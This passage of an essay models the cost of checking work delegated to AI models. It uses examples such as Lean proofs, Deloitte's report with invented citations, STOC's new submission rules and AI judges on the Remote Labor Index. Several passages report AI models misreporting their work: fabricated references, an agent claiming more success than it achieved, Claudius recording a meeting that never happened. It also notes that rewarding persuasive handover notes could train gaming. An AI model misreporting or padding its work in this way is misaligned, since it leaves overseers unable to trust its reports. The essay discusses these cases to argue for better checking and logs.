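That is just over half the original hour. If nobody checks, *c* and *d* are both zero and every error gets through, so the total is 1 + 0.2 × 300 = 61 minutes, slightly worse than doing the task by hand.

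The value of *d* depends on the accountant's own skill, which may fade, as the Polish endoscopists' may have done, or never form, as with the developers who couldn't debug Trio code. If *d* falls to 0.4, the total rises to 55.2 minutes and almost all of the saving is gone. She might not notice, because the increase comes from errors she misses, while she still spends 15 minutes on each check and has fewer repairs to make.

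Each error she catches costs *r* instead of *L*, so checking every task is worthwhile if

*c* < *ed*(*L* − *r*)

With the original figures, the right side is 41.6 minutes and the check takes 15. For a model that errs in 5% of tasks, the right side falls to 10.4 minutes, and the firm would lose time by checking everything. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 7%.

A better model may also make errors that are harder to catch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that this model's weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Suppose a new model halves *e* to 0.1, but the remaining errors are subtler and *d* drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The share of tasks with an uncaught error stays at 4% (0.2 × 0.2 before, 0.1 × 0.4 after), so the firm saves some repair time but its clients are no better off.

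At the other extreme, *e* could be set to 1, because every piece of work in Epoch's test fell short in some way. With the other figures unchanged, the total for delegation is then 108 minutes. That figure is too pessimistic for work that is 82% right, because the repairs would often take less than 40 minutes and some faults would do little harm. But the calculation shows how a model can be quite useful to a person working on the task anyway and still be a bad substitute for her.

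The formula treats work done by hand as free of errors. If the accountant gets 5% of tasks wrong and nobody notices, an average loss of 300 minutes per error raises her 60 minutes per task to 75. The formula also ignores false alarms, in which a checker "corrects" something that was right. An average loss of 300 minutes can mean many small embarrassments or a rare disaster that the firm would not survive, and a sensible firm would treat these differently. The formula counts all minutes equally, although the checker's time often costs more because the checker is more senior than the person who would otherwise have done the task. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, although the firm saves the checking time and a customer or patient may bear the loss from a missed error. Finally, it leaves out the practice that the accountant gets from doing the task herself.

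### A proof in Lean and a report by Deloitte

The values of *c* and *d* depend heavily on the kind of work. Mathematics written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, is among the easiest work to check. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel tests each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The test is the same for proofs of any length, whether a person or a model wrote them. For errors of reasoning, *d* is practically 1 and *c* is some computer time.

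People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. To do this, they need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

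No proof checker can verify a consultant's report. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte Australia on automated penalties in the welfare system, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to the Associated Press, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that a language model had been used to help produce the report, and the government department said that the recommendations had not changed.

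False references are some of the easiest errors to find in such a report. Looking up a title takes about a minute, so someone could have checked a hundred in under two hours. It takes far longer to judge whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the recommendations follow from the evidence. If nobody at Deloitte or in the department had looked up the titles, readers had little reason to assume that anyone had done the harder checks. Rudge caught the error because he knew the field, and neither Deloitte nor the department paid him for it.

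### A conference with twice as many papers

Lean can settle whether a theorem is true, but a conference also has to decide whether the result is interesting and whether its authors can explain it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the organizers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665.

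In the document explaining its new rules, STOC blames AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such people probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. Submissions have grown at other conferences too. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

The 2027 rules limit each author to five submissions and make every submission public under its authors' names. STOC's call for papers also says that all authors must be human and are responsible for what they submit. Authors and reviewers may both use language models if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's video instructions say that reviewers don't have to watch it, but may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering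 the paper's technical merits.

The video saves the committee time on checking. The committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, though outside reviewers take on some of these. Working through a difficult proof can take days, but half an hour of video may be enough to show that the author doesn't understand it. Much of the work shifts to the authors, who have to prepare the talk, and this may discourage people from submitting papers they haven't read closely. In effect, authors may use a model as a collaborator, but the rules are meant to keep out papers where it substituted for the author.

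A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof, though, not that the proof is correct. Reviewers could also reject a true and important theorem because its author speaks badly. That would be strange for a journal, but it makes more sense for STOC, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another's talks. Submissions more than doubled despite the limit, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. STOC describes the rules as experiments.

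### Sampling, sources and stated doubt

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample. If the checker finds no errors in a sample of 50 tasks, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, it needs about 300 tasks without an error. Both figures assume that the checker catches every error. If she catches only 80%, the true error rate is a quarter higher than the one she observes, so the firm should occasionally plant known errors to measure her detection rate, *d*.

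When tasks are alike and the firm already knows the error rate, it should check all of them or none, because each check is equally worthwhile. Checking a sample is useful because the firm usually doesn't know the error rate, and the rate can change when the developer updates the model or clients send different work. The firm can also check more often where an error would do the most damage. It should not assume that short tasks are safe, because models did no better on the shorter projects in the Remote Labor Index.

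Traceable sources make each check faster. In the overnight reconciliation, the manager can confirm an adjustment in about a minute if the file points to the invoice behind it. If such references cut *c* from 15 minutes to 5, the average time in the accountant's example falls from 34.4 minutes to 24.4. A program can also test whether a cited document exists, which would have caught Deloitte's missing books. Someone still has to read the document to find out whether it supports the claim, but this is much quicker if the model gives the page and passage. A page full of genuine references may look so reliable that nobody opens them.

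A model can also flag the uncertain parts of its work so that people check only those. This works only if the errors are mostly in the flagged parts. In the accountant's example, 20 tasks in every 100 contain an error. If the model flags 30 tasks, including 16 of those with errors, checking only the flagged tasks takes an average of 32.2 minutes per task, slightly less than checking everything. If the 30 include only 10 of the tasks with errors, the average is 44.7 minutes.

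Models cannot yet reliably judge their own results. GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its token budget for a discovery, so it probably would not have flagged the budget as doubtful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could devise a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

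### Models that check other models

Checking by a second model is cheap, and the Center for AI Safety tested whether it could replace the human experts who grade the Remote Labor Index. The center built a judge from a leading model. The judge opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center set the judge's threshold so that its results on four older AI systems matched the human graders' overall acceptance rate of 3.3%, then gave it work from two newer models.

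| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, so people must have rejected at least 65% of what the judge accepted. This can happen even with a judge that catches 88% of the bad work, because about 94% of GPT-5.5's work was unacceptable. The judge accepted only a small part of that bad work, but this was still more than all the good work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm compare two models, but the firm should not let it decide what to send to a client.

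One of GPT-5.5's projects was hard to judge. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around. Current models are weak at operating such programs, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

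A second model is more useful as a critic that raises objections before a person checks the work. In the latest tests on the Remote Labor Index, an independent critic examined each draft as a demanding client would, and the worker revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says that this improved the results, but gives no figures for the same models without the critic. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors a similar tool for the 2026 conference, based on Google's Gemini, which looked for technical mistakes before the deadline. If the critic misses an error, the person checking afterwards can still find it.

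The critic adds more if it catches errors the person would miss. If she catches 80% of errors and the critic independently catches half, only 10% get past both. If the critic catches only errors she would have found anyway, 20% still get through, although she has fewer to repair. A critic that runs on the worker's own model may overlook the same problems, as the shop's AI boss did. Epoch found that models favour their own output, so it seems sensible not to tell the critic who wrote the work.

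The critic in the Remote Labor Index only looked for faults in the worker's drafts. A firm that runs several agents on its monthly accounts could likewise make one of them responsible for the final check and record which one. If the firm tells all of them to look for mistakes, each may leave the checking to the others.

### What a substitute should hand over with its work

Developers usually train a model to lower *e*, but an employer bears the whole sum. Suppose one model errs in 15% of tasks and delivers a finished file with no explanation. A check takes 25 minutes and catches 60% of the errors, so with the accountant's other figures the sum is 47.6 minutes per task. A second model errs in 20% of tasks, but its files are so easy to follow that a check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of the errors, which brings the sum down to 24.2 minutes. The second model is the better substitute here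 despite making more mistakes, unless the mistakes that get through are much more harmful.

The handover should begin with whatever could change the reader's decision. For the reconciliation, this means the unresolved $800 invoice, any assumption the model made because nobody was there to ask, and anything it was told to do but didn't. The handover should then list the sources for each figure and the checks the model ran, including those that failed. It should also include files that a person can open and change. The bathroom client needs the 3D model as well as the picture, to judge the work and to alter it later. The handover should be short, because reading it is part of *c*.

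Some checks take a model almost no effort, and it should do them before it hands anything over. Scale AI, which helped develop the Remote Labor Index, analysed the failed projects from 2025 and found incomplete or malformed files in 35.7% of them, such as videos that broke off early and empty folders. A model can find an empty folder by opening it, but it would need better judgement for the larger group, the 45.6% of failed projects that were not up to professional standard.

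A developer could train for good handovers by giving the work to a checker who has fifteen minutes to decide whether it is right. The reward would go up when the checker accepts sound work and when she rejects faulty work. If only acceptance counted, the model would learn to write persuasive notes, and training would reward GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. People are too slow and expensive to do this for thousands of training runs, so another model would have to do most of the checking. This has the same problem as using simulated students, because a model may catch things that a tired manager would miss, or miss things that she would see at once.

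The employer also needs a way to check the handover itself. A model that can invent a reference can also invent a test it never ran. The shop's Claudius, for example, recorded a meeting with security that never took place. The software around the model should therefore keep its own log of which files the model opened and which programs it ran, in a place where the model can't edit it. If the model reports that it compared all the delivery records, a manager can then check in seconds whether it opened them.
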